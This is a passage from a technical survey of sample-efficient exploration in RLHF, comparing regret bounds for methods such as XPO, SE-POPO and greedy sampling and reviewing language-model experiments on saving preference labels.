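Where the logistic curve is flat, a small error in a preference probability becomes a large error in the reward difference. The reward error is approximately the probability error divided by the slope of the curve. A probability error of 0.001 becomes a reward error of 0.004 when the two rewards are equal, 0.15 when they differ by 5, and 22 when they differ by 10. In the last case, the learner's estimate of the difference is almost useless.

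Proofs for optimistic methods typically bound regret by errors in reward, then bound those errors by errors in preference probabilities. XPO's proof uses the smallest slope for every pair, which puts a factor of e^(2R) into its bound on the shortfall and therefore e^(4R) into its number of rounds.

A large R is realistic if some answers are plainly wrong. If people prefer one answer to another 99% of the time, the reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model is about 4.6. With R equal to that difference, e^(4R) is 99⁴, or about 96 million.

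Xie and colleagues called the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) treat this as a conjecture and claim to refute it with an algorithm, SE-POPO. They attribute the dependence to the choice of pairs, because a weak second answer loses consistently even to a first answer that is far from the best. They made this argument informally seven months before Li and Yan proved a version of it.

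### SE-POPO improves its opponent in stages

SE-POPO repeatedly runs a simpler algorithm, POPO, which draws the first answer from its current policy and the second from a fixed policy called the sampler. POPO's training objective is the DPO log-likelihood plus a bonus equal to the estimated probability that the policy's answer beats the sampler's.

This bonus levels off once an answer wins nearly every time. If an answer's estimated advantage over the sampler rises from 5 to 10, a bonus based on reward rises by 5, but POPO's bonus rises by only 0.007. POPO therefore learns to win comparisons with the sampler, and its proof does not need to convert probabilities into rewards. Over T rounds, its total shortfall in winning probability, compared with the best policy, is of order √(dT) when β is small enough, with no factor that depends on R.

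A policy can win most comparisons against a weak sampler and still be far from the best policy. SE-POPO therefore runs POPO R times (rounded up), using the policy from each run as the sampler for the next. Suppose the best answer beats the sampler's by 10 in reward, so that it wins 99.995% of comparisons. An answer that wins 95% is already better than the sampler's by 2.9, and POPO can get within five percentage points of the best win rate without exponentially many labels. The proof relies on an improvement of only about 1 per run, so it needs R runs.

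Eventually the sampler is good enough that the policy's answers exceed its answers by at most 1 in reward. For such pairs, Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in winning probability. Their theorem follows: SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best in plain reward after order

d · R⁷ · log|F| / ε²

labels, up to logarithmic factors, where |F| is the number of reward functions under consideration. The table compares only the factors that depend on the reward range.

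| R | XPO, e^(4R) | SE-POPO, R⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,980 | 128 |
| 5 | 485 million | 78,125 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

The stages also solve the problem on which XPO failed. In the first stage, the learner finds that the best answer and the runner-up both beat the poor one. It then uses a mixture of the two as the sampler, so it compares them directly in the next stage.

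The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two answers, although an appendix extends it to more general classes. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so at T = 10,000, β should be well below 0.01. It allows a reference policy that rarely gives the best answers, but the KL divergence of the best policy from it must stay bounded.

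### The version that Chen and colleagues trained

Computing the gradient of POPO's bonus requires fresh answers from the policy at every training step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Their practical version drops the part of the bonus that needs those answers. The remaining part lowers the probability of the sampler's answers, much as XPO's term lowers the probability of the reference policy's answers, but its value always lies between 0 and 1. They prove that POPO's guarantee still holds with this change when β is small.

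They trained Llama-3-8B in three iterations, using a reward model instead of human labellers. On new prompts like those used in training, scored by the same reward model, the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. These gaps are far smaller than the differences between the bounds.

A separate test used iterative DPO without a bonus and varied only the source of the second answer. After three iterations, the model beat the initial model in 91.2% of comparisons when both training answers had come from the current policy, and in 89.4% when one had come from the initial model. Chen and colleagues report a much larger difference in average reward, also in favour of drawing both answers from the current policy. Their table shows the opposite for the third iteration, with −2.63 when both came from the current policy and −0.02 when one came from the initial model.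 The two values are probably swapped, since the main results list −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO. With that correction, the test supports their explanation of why a weak second answer slows learning. It also shows that drawing both answers from the current policy can work well in practice, despite the trap Li and Yan found for VPO.

### Which objective the learner is judged on

XPO's theorem concerns the KL-penalised objective, while SE-POPO's concerns plain reward. This difference matters because the penalised objective sometimes depends on the exact size of a large reward gap, which a learner needs many comparisons to estimate, whichever pairs it chooses.

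Suppose there are only two answers, whose rewards differ by either R or R − 1. The reference policy gives the better one with probability e^(−(R − 1/2)/β), so a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of R − 1/2. The result is a net gain of 1/2 if the difference is R and a net loss of 1/2 if it is R − 1. Only comparisons between the two answers are informative, and the worse answer wins them with probability about e^(−R) if the difference is R and e^(1−R) if it is R − 1. Telling the cases apart therefore takes on the order of e^R labels, or about 22,000 at R = 10. Until then, when β is small, every learner loses at least about 1/4 per round in one of the two cases. Without the penalty, the best policy is the same in both cases, and a single label almost always reveals it.

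Xie and colleagues' remark is therefore right for the penalised objective if β is fixed and the reference policy can be this poor. For plain reward, SE-POPO is a counterexample to it. Li and Yan's bound is consistent with the two-answer example, because (1/q)^β equals e^(R − 1/2) there. They claim polynomial dependence on every parameter, but they count q as a parameter, and q can be exponentially small.

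SE-POPO does not settle Li and Yan's conjecture either, because the conjecture concerns β > 0 and SE-POPO lets β shrink towards zero, where Li and Yan's own rate approaches √T. Li and Yan do not cite SE-POPO, and they describe their algorithm as the first, to their knowledge, with regret polynomial in all parameters. SE-POPO's theorem bounds the final policy's shortfall, not regret.

SE-POPO's theorem also covers only single-step answers. It does not automatically extend to the many-step tasks that PR-LSVI handles. In those tasks, chance can make even the best policy for plain reward depend on how large the reward gaps are.

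## Sampling without an exploration bonus: greedy algorithms and logarithmic regret

XPO, VPO and SE-POPO change the training objective so that the learner tries unfamiliar answers. A greedy learner only estimates the reward, computes the best policy under that estimate, and draws answers from it. In an ordinary bandit problem, such a learner can settle permanently on a poor answer. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is random, so the learner always keeps some chance of trying every answer. This randomness can be enough for regret of order log T on the KL-penalised objective, but the proven bounds contain a factor exponential in 1/β.

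### Why small errors cost little under a penalty

A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is β times its KL divergence from π⋆. Suppose two answers are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. A learner that wrongly estimates one answer's reward to be 0.1 higher than the other's gives that answer 52.5% of the time and loses 0.00125 per round. If the error doubles to 0.2, the loss quadruples to 0.005.

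The loss is quadratic because the policy changes smoothly with the estimated reward, and the policy's value is highest when the estimate is correct. A smooth function is flat at its maximum, so a small error has no first-order effect. Without the penalty, the best policy jumps from one answer to another when their estimated order changes, so an error of 0.1 in the estimated difference between their rewards can reduce the expected reward by up to 0.1.

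Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use a general form of this inequality:

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E[(r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))²].

Here π̂ is the optimal policy for the estimate r̂, and the answers y come from the optimal policy for some reward function between r̂ and r. The proof largely follows *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao et al., 2024).

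After t informative labels, the error in an estimate is typically of order 1/√t. Over a million rounds, losses of 1/√t add up to about 2,000, while losses of 1/t add up to about 14. The second sum grows like log T over T rounds, so losses of 1/t give logarithmic regret.

### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the faster rate to Tiapkin and colleagues, who in 2023 obtained a sample complexity of order 1/ε for small and linear decision processes. *Sharp Analysis* extended this rate to any finite class of N reward functions. Its bound is of order log N/(βε), plus a term that depends on how well the data cover the possible answers and can be arbitrarily large. The paper also proved a lower bound of order log N/(βε), so no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/β.

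The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues on logarithmic regret removed the coverage requirement by adding an exploration bonus. When the learner observes rewards directly, regret is of order (d/β) · log(NT), where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class.

The bonus matters because overrating an answer is easier to correct than underrating one. A learner shows an overrated answer often and soon corrects its estimate, but it shows an underrated answer less often and may take a long time to notice the error. A bonus keeps the estimated reward at or above the true one, so the analysis can bound the learner's loss using errors on the answers it shows. A greedy learner has no such protection against underrating an answer.

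### The greedy algorithm

Wu and colleagues' learner starts from the reference policy and repeats three steps.

1. It receives a prompt, draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks for a label.
2. It fits a reward function to all the labels by maximum likelihood, choosing from a finite class that contains the true one. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.
3. Its next policy is the optimal policy for the fitted reward under the KL penalty.

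With an exact fit, this is XPO with its bonus set to zero. The learner does not need to compute a confidence set or search for uncertain answers, and it labels every pair.

Wu and colleagues also analyse a general preference model, which assumes only that, for any two answers, there is a fixed probability that one is preferred to the other. This covers preferences that no reward function can represent, such as when people usually prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

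Without rewards, the learner needs a different definition of the best policy. Wu and colleagues use a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred answer, and each pays β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. That policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats the equilibrium policy)/β).

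The winning probability replaces the reward. The policy appears on both sides of this definition, so Wu and colleagues compute the policy in their simulations by applying the formula repeatedly until the policy stops changing. Regret measures how much the learner's policy loses, relative to the equilibrium, against an opponent chosen to exploit it.

For both models, Wu and colleagues prove regret of order d · log(NT/δ), where δ is the probability of failure and N is the number of candidate reward or preference functions. For general preferences, this bound improves on an earlier result by Ye and colleagues, which implied only √T regret.

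### How close the learner stays to the reference policy

The proof relies on a simple property of the optimal policies. A reward between 0 and 1 multiplies an answer's reference probability by a number between 1 and e^(1/β), and the normaliser lies in the same range. Every policy that is optimal for some such reward therefore satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

At β = 1, an answer that the reference policy gives 10% of the time has a probability between 3.7% and 27% under every policy the greedy learner might use, so it keeps appearing in the data even if the learner badly underestimates its reward. The same limits apply to the optimal policy π⋆, so an answer that is rare under the reference policy cannot be common under π⋆.

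The proof then has three steps. First, the quadratic inequality bounds the loss by the expected squared error under some intermediate policy. Second, that policy and the learner's policy are both within a factor e^(1/β) of the reference policy, so switching from one to the other increases the expected squared error by at most a factor e^(2/β). Third, the squared errors are summed over the pairs shown, and the eluder dimension bounds the total.

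The limits depend on the ratio of the reward range to β. If rewards differed by up to R, the limits would be e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β), so a range of 5 with β = 1 gives the same limits as a range of 1 with β = 0.2.

### Reading the constants

The theorem as stated shows only a factor e^(1/β), but the appendix gives larger constants. Under the Bradley-Terry model, regret is at most

(4/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

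The factor in front of d is 80 at β = 1 and about 8 × 10⁸⁹ at β = 0.01. For general preferences, the factor is

(4/β) · e^(3/β) · (4e^(6/β)/β² + 1),

which is about 130,000 at β = 1 and 10³⁹⁸ at β = 0.01.

The Bradley-Terry constant is also too small by a factor of 2e, because the proof squares an inequality without squaring the 2e in it. The corrected constant is 437 at β = 1. At that β, a learner that always used the reference policy would lose at most 1/8 per round. With d = 10, 1,000 candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, the corrected bound improves on this only after about 820,000 rounds.

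At β = 0.01, no feasible run is long enough for either bound to be informative. InstructGPT worked best with β close to this value, although its training rewards were not confined to a range of 1.

Wu and colleagues tested only strong penalties in their simulations. They compared greedy sampling with methods that add some optimism, using five-dimensional prompts, six answers and β = 1. All the regret curves had a similar shape, but greedy sampling had slightly higher regret in the long run. The greedy method also converged with β = 1/2 and β = 1/3.

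### Why online DPO can still fail

Xie and colleagues' example, in which online DPO can fail for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, satisfies the assumptions of the greedy theorem. Its two candidate policies correspond to two reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which rates both answers equally. If ties go to the reference policy, greedy sampling fails here for the same reason as online DPO. The labels cannot distinguish the two candidates until the better answer appears by chance.

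This failure is consistent with the theorem because the theorem's bound is much larger than the loss. At β = 0.01, the learner loses 3/8 per round for about 134,000 rounds, or about 50,000 in total, while the bound exceeds 10⁸⁹. The bounded ratio ensures that greedy sampling covers every answer the reference policy can give, but at β = 0.01 it guarantees only that the learner gives each answer at least e^(−100) times as often as the reference policy does.

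At β = 1, missing a very rare answer makes little difference, because the optimal policy gives any answer at most 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does. Xie and colleagues' construction therefore requires β below about 0.087.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small change to the example shows that greedy sampling cannot avoid some exponential factor, at least with this rule for ties. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the better answer with probability e^(−1/(2β)). For small β, the optimal policy almost always gives the better answer, and its penalised value is about 1/2 higher than the reference policy's. The better answer takes on the order of e^(1/(2β)) rounds to appear, which is more than 10²¹ rounds at β = 0.01.

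Li and Yan's counterexamples concern learners with a bonus, and their conjecture excludes algorithms with exponential factors, so neither conflicts with the greedy theorem.

### Regret without the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension measures how often a learner can still be uncertain about a new comparison after fitting the old ones. Two reward functions in the class may predict different reward gaps for a new pair of answers. The difference between their predictions is divided by the square root of λ plus the sum of their squared differences on all past pairs, where λ is a small positive number. The uncertainty U is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions in the class. A large U means that two functions agree closely on the past pairs but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest total of min(1, U²) over any sequence of T comparisons.

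For linear rewards, U is closely related to the length u(z) that APPO computes, and the eluder dimension is on the order of the number of features times log T. For other classes, it can be far larger than log N, the logarithm of the number of functions. Suppose there are a million answers and a million candidate reward functions, each giving reward 1 to a different answer and 0 to the rest. A learner can try answers one by one and, as long as each gives 0, still not know the reward of the next. The eluder dimension is therefore about a million, although log N is only about 14.

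Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove that greedy sampling does not need this measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, regret is of order

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The proof uses the bounded ratio again. In round t, the learner's fitted reward must have a small total squared error on the pairs drawn by all t − 1 earlier policies. The probability that each of those policies assigns to a response is within a factor e^(2/β) of the probability under any policy relevant to the current round. The current squared error is therefore at most about e^(2/β)/t times a logarithm, and summing the 1/t factor over rounds gives another logarithm.

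The example with a million answers shows how this is possible. If the reference policy gives all the answers equally often and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the rewarded answer less than three times in a million. A learner that never finds it loses less than 1 in total over a million rounds. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives that answer 99.8% of the time, and a learner that has not found it loses about 0.3 per round, so finding it matters. The factor e^(2/β) at this β is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

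Wang and colleagues also sharpen the result for general preferences by relating the loss directly to the divergence between the learner's policy and its opponent's best response. They compare greedy sampling with versions that add an exploration bonus. With the bonus, regret is of order the smaller of d/β and √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

The table lists only the factors that depend on β. The last column gives the β at which each factor alone reaches a million. Below that β, a greedy bound gives no information about a run of a million rounds, even if d and the logarithms are small.

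| Result | Factor | β = 1 | β = 0.01 | β at which it reaches 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Bradley-Terry, with or without d | e^(2/β)/β | 7.4 | 7 × 10⁸⁸ | 0.17 |
| Greedy, general preferences, with d (Wu and colleagues) | e^(9/β)/β³ | 8,100 | 7 × 10³⁹⁶ | 0.71 |
| Greedy, general preferences, with d (Wang and colleagues) | e^(1/β)/β | 2.7 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.09 |
| Greedy, general preferences, without d | e^(3/β)/β | 20 | 2 × 10¹³² | 0.24 |
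| With a bonus, either model | 1/β | 1 | 100 | Not relevant, since √(dT) also applies |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the greedy bound is smaller than the bound with a bonus when e^(2/β) · log T is less than d. For a million rounds and d = 1,000, β must be above about 0.47. With a smaller β, and so a weaker penalty, the algorithm with a bonus has the better guarantee.

A simulation by Wang and colleagues showed the same pattern. It had three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions, and the learner observed rewards directly. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than a learner with a bonus under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret as β fell towards 0.0005. Wu and colleagues' simulations used different feedback and a different bonus, and greedy sampling did slightly worse than the learner with a bonus at β = 1, so a bonus isn't always harmful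 under a strong penalty.

Wu and colleagues' offline theorem covers the case where both answers in every pair come from the reference policy. The number of labels needed is then of order e^(2/β) · log N/(βε), which has the same exponential factor as the online bound but does not depend on the eluder dimension. The theorems therefore do not show that a greedy learner benefits from collecting its labels online, even for β near 1, where the bounds are informative.

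### When logarithmic regret begins

The logarithmic rate also improves on √T only once T is large enough, whichever algorithm the learner uses. Ji and colleagues determine the best possible regret almost exactly for K answers, no prompts and directly observed rewards. When β is at least √(K/T), their algorithm, which uses a bonus, has regret of order (K/β) · log² T, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below order (K/β) · log(β²T/K). When β is smaller than √(K/T), the best rate is √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, the same as without a penalty.

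The rate therefore changes after about K/β² rounds. For ten answers (K = 10), this is 10 rounds at β = 1 and 100,000 rounds at β = 0.01. Even after a million rounds at β = 0.01, the lower bound is about 2,300, ignoring constants, compared with 3,200 for √(KT). After 100 million rounds, the lower bound is 6,900 and √(KT) is 31,600.

To prove the lower bound, Ji and colleagues needed a new kind of hard problem, in which half of the K answers are slightly better or worse than average. The standard construction makes the rewards of only one or two answers uncertain. This is not hard enough here because a strong penalty keeps every good policy spread over all K answers, so an error about one of them affects only about 1/K of the learner's behaviour. In the new problem, the learner has seen each answer about t/K times after t rounds, and its errors are of order √(K/t). The quadratic loss is then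 of order K/(βt) per round, which adds up to (K/β) · log T.

### Fewer labels for the same regret

The quadratic loss also reduces the number of labels needed for a given level of regret. Suppose a learner labels its first n rounds, then uses a randomly chosen policy from those rounds without collecting more labels. Its average loss per round is about 1/n, up to constants and logarithms, so its total regret over T rounds is about T/n. Regret of order T^(1−a) therefore takes about n = T^a labels, compared with the T^(2a) that Sekhari and colleagues proved necessary for plain reward.

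For a million rounds, 1,000 labels give penalised regret of order 1,000, compared with 31,600 for plain reward. If each label costs c, the total cost T/n + cn is smallest at n = √(T/c), where it equals 2√(cT), so it grows like √T rather than T^(2/3). This improvement depends on the objective, because a learner with low penalised regret may still lose plain reward in every round. The calculation also omits a multiplicative factor, which for greedy sampling is e^(2/β)/β.

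### Other penalties

Some developers replace the KL penalty because a model trained with it can still exploit errors in its reward estimate. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies penalties of the form E[f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], where the answers y are drawn from the reference policy π_ref and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The KL penalty is the case f(u) = u log u.

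An algorithm with an exploration bonus provably achieves regret of order (C/β) · d · log(NT/δ) under the Bradley-Terry model. The true reward must belong to the given finite class, and the penalty must ensure that the optimal policy gives every answer a positive probability. The second condition excludes total variation distance and the plain chi-squared divergence.

The constant C depends on the penalty. It is the largest value of 1/(u · f″(u)), where u is the ratio of a policy's probability to the reference policy's. For the usual KL penalty, C is 1. Adding a chi-squared term changes the expression to 1/(1 + 2u), which is always below 1. For the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, C is the largest ratio u. If one answer has reward 1 and the rest have 0, the reference policy gives the good answer 1% of the time, and β = 0.5, this ratio is about 50. The logarithmic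 rate can therefore have a large constant when good answers are rare.

Computing the bonus takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes a method that chooses answers according to how sensitive the optimal policy is to changes in reward. The method's final policy has a shortfall of order 1/T.

### When no candidate reward is correct

All the results above assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for learners that observe rewards directly. It measures misspecification by ζ, the largest error of the best candidate over all prompts and answers. The algorithm uses an exploration bonus and requires ζ in advance. For single-step problems, the paper proves a regret bound with an explicit misspecification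 term. The result for many-step problems assumes further conditions on the confidence bounds and the uncertainty.

Because the loss is quadratic, if a candidate's reward has an uncorrectable error of at most ζ everywhere, the policy it implies loses at most ζ²/(2β) per round. For ζ = 0.05 and β = 1, this is 0.00125, or 1,250 over a million rounds. At β = 0.01 the formula gives 0.125 per round, but the loss also cannot exceed 2ζ = 0.1. Small errors in the reward model therefore do little harm when the penalty is strong, but can do almost as much harm under a weak penalty as under none.

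### Judging only the top-ranked answer

Greedy methods such as DPO often work well in practice at values of β for which their guarantees are vacuous. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that penalised regret sets a stricter standard than many users need. To meet it, the learner must recover all the probabilities in π⋆, but a user who takes only the answer with the highest estimated reward just needs the learner to identify the best answer.

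Kang therefore measures the plain reward lost by the top-ranked answer. If a greedy learner draws both training answers from its current policy, its expected total regret stays below a constant, however long it runs. If the reference policy draws the labeled pairs instead, the expected reward lost by the top-ranked answer falls exponentially with the number of labels.

Both theorems require exact fitting, a compact class of reward functions that contains the true one, and a margin. The margin condition requires that, under every reward function in the class, the best answer to almost every prompt has a reward higher than any other answer's by at least a fixed amount. This excludes Xie and colleagues' example, because one of its reward functions gives both answers the same reward.

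The online constant is still exponential in 1/β. With two answers per label and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in the proof can reach e^(8/β), which is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 10³⁴⁷ at β = 0.01. The theorem explains why identifying the best answer can be easier than learning the whole policy, but not why greedy methods work when the penalty is weak.

Kang tested the claim with six answers and β equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. To satisfy the margin condition for the true reward, the program generated random problems until it found one, the 47th, where the best answer led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. Averaged over 50 runs, the top-ranked answer's loss was close to zero well before round 100.

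## Language-model experiments on saving labels

The simulations accompanying the greedy theorems use three to six possible answers. Experiments with language models test whether a learner can save labels when the possible answers are practically unlimited. The methods tested are training online, choosing which answers to compare, and leaving some pairs unlabelled, and many experiments combine them. Reported savings range from none to a factor of ten. The labels usually come from a reward model or another language model rather than from people.

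### Online training with an ensemble of reward models

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest saving. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its full method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the trained model's answer beats the starting model's. The experiments trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human comparisons simulated the labeller, drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability.

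They compared four learners:

- The offline learner labels answers from the starting model only, then fits a reward model and trains the policy.
- The periodic learner collects answers from its latest policy and retrains from scratch after every 25,600 labels.
- The online learner updates its reward model and policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it generates sixteen answers and labels two of them at random.
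- The exploring learner works like the online learner but labels the most informative pair among the sixteen.

The difference between the online and exploring learners shows the effect of choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues say online training and exploration each bring very large gains, but the tenfold figure is for the two combined.

The exploring learner measures uncertainty with an ensemble of 100 small reward networks added to its main reward model. Each combines a fixed random network with one trained on the labels. The trained part can compensate for the random part on answers like those already labelled, so the ensemble's predictions tend to agree there but differ on unfamiliar answers. The learner requests a label for the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the ensemble.

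Because the rule uses probabilities instead of rewards, it tends to avoid pairs where the networks strongly favor the same response. If two networks predict reward differences of −1 and 1, their preference probabilities are 27% and 73%. If they predict 5 and 10, they disagree more about the reward, but their probabilities are nearly equal, at 99.3% and 99.995%.

One prompt was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The rule ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair of answers, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. The learner had no labels yet, so its ensemble could only reflect how differently the language model represents the two answers in a pair. At first, then, the rule mainly avoids comparing paraphrases.

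In online training, performance collapsed after some number of batches. The training signal for an answer is its estimated probability of beating the other answer, minus one half, so the two signals for a pair add up to zero. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each signal. They also tried training the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their main online method.

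The paper projects that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. The projection comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to each learner's win rates. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so it provides no data near a billion labels. The paper also does not state how many times each run was repeated, so the tenfold figure has no stated margin of error.

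### Double Thompson sampling

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged and trained only a reward model on top of it. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate answers, and the learner chose two to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels. To test the learner, Dwaracherla and colleagues used its reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers and compared that answer with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

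The learner represented its uncertainty with ten small networks that started from different random weights. A penalty for moving away from those weights kept the networks from becoming too similar. The learner then used double Thompson sampling to choose a pair, as follows.

1. The learner picks one of the ten networks at random and takes the candidate that this network rates highest.
2. It picks a network at random again and takes that network's favourite, repeating until it gets a different candidate.
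3. If 30 attempts all give the same candidate, it picks the other answer at random.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance reached with 30,000 randomly sampled pairs. The best method without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high estimated rewards, did much worse. The win-rate curves were averages over five runs.

Double Thompson sampling focuses on answers that might be best, but it never skips a label. When all ten networks prefer the same candidate, it compares that candidate with a random one, whereas AURORA's rule would stop asking about the prompt. The theorem for preference-based Thompson sampling does not cover this method either, because exact posterior sampling is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size, according to *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024).

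The 2024 experiment also tested the variance rule that Asghari and colleagues later used. The rule did very well early but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept gathering information about poor answers. The later experiment may have suited the rule better because the candidates came from an improving policy, so fewer were poor.

When the simulated labeller labelled the same pair twice, the two labels agreed only 62% of the time on average. For a pair with exactly that agreement rate, the preferred response wins about 75% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1. The experiment therefore hardly tests the very lopsided comparisons that produce exponential factors in the theory.

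### Skipping labels with ADPO

ADPO, the language-model version of APPO, leaves some pairs unlabelled. Ji and colleagues tested it by training a supervised version of Zephyr-7B on a fixed dataset of about 62,000 answer pairs, which they describe as human-labelled. The model being trained did not generate these answers, so the experiment tests label skipping but not online data collection.

ADPO uses the recorded label if the model's predicted reward difference is below a threshold of 1.5, meaning that its predicted preference probability is between 18% and 82%. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The paper's equation reverses this rule, but its text and results follow the version given here.) Unlike APPO's measure, a small predicted difference does not necessarily mean that the model has more to learn, because two equally good answers should have a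 small difference however much it has learned.

The scores below are averages over six standard benchmarks.

| Training method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None after supervised training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO scored 0.35 points higher than full DPO with about half the labels. But DPO gained only 0.06 points from its last 26,300 labels, so stopping before them would have saved 42% of the labels with almost no loss in score. ADPO without pseudo-labels used more labels than DPO stopped early and scored slightly lower. ADPO's improvement therefore seems to come from training on the model's own predictions (the pseudo-labels) rather than from choosing better pairs to label.

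The improvement is also uneven. ADPO scored 3.64 points higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but 0.31 points lower on average across the other five benchmarks. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels and its TruthfulQA score rose further. However, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 27.9 before preference training to 20.4. Ji and colleagues report one score per setting with no margin of error, so the 0.35-point difference in average score across all six benchmarks is hard to interpret.

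### Exploration bonuses in the training loss

The SELM experiments of Zhang and colleagues used prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and labels from PairRM, a small ranking model. Three rounds of SELM raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, by 16.24 percentage points for Zephyr-7B and 11.75 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These gains are relative to the starting models, so they include the benefit of preference training. Zhang and colleagues also report that SELM beat iterative DPO in direct comparisons, which is better evidence for the bonus, but they do not measure how many labels the bonus saves.

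Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare several bonuses in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They propose DEPO, which adds an uncertainty estimate to POPO's bonus. They represent each answer by 512 numbers derived from the reference model's last layer and calculate each pair's uncertainty from a matrix like APPO's V. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with each method, using labels from a reward model. The table gives the results after the third round, with the paper's margins. The last two columns are win rates over the starting model, judged by the reward model that supplied the training labels.

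| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 91.2 ± 0.47 |
| XPO | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 91.6 ± 0.35 |
| POPO | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 92.4 ± 0.67 |
| DEPO | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 74.1 ± 0.53 | 92.8 ± 0.39 |

All the bonuses improved on DPO's AlpacaEval score by more than the stated margins. The differences in win rate are much smaller, and some lie within the margins. Every method drew its answers the same way, so XPO ran without the reference-policy comparisons that its basic algorithm uses.

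The experiment gave each method the same number of rounds, but the intermediate scores allow a rough estimate of the labels saved. On prompts like those in training, DEPO's win rate rose from 68.9% after two rounds to 74.1% after three. By linear interpolation, it passed DPO's final 72.5% after about 2.7 rounds, which would mean about 10% fewer labels if the rounds are equal in size. The same calculation for general prompts gives about 16%.

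DEPO's uncertainty estimate probably did not cause these gains. The practical training objective adds each past pair's uncertainty to the input of a logistic function. With the chosen settings, this adds only about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes that pair's effect on the model's weights by at most about 2%. The printed objective also reverses the sign of POPO's bonus, perhaps through a misprint, so it would favour the sampler's past answers instead of discouraging them. However, DEPO's labelled pairs were more varied than those of the other methods, as intended.

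In its theorem, the paper claims lower regret for an idealised version of DEPO when the labelled pairs cover every direction well. If the average squared feature difference is at least γ in every direction, the bound's exploration term changes from d√T to √(dT/γ), ignoring other factors. But feature differences have length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d, and the new term is never smaller than d√T, apart from constants and logarithms.

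In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, labeling whichever program passed more test cases as the preferred one. The share of medium-difficulty problems solved rose from 3.8% to 14.5% with iterative DPO, 15.2% with XPO and 18.8% with DEPO. Most of the improvement came from preference training without an exploration bonus, as in iterative DPO.

### When random selection does as well

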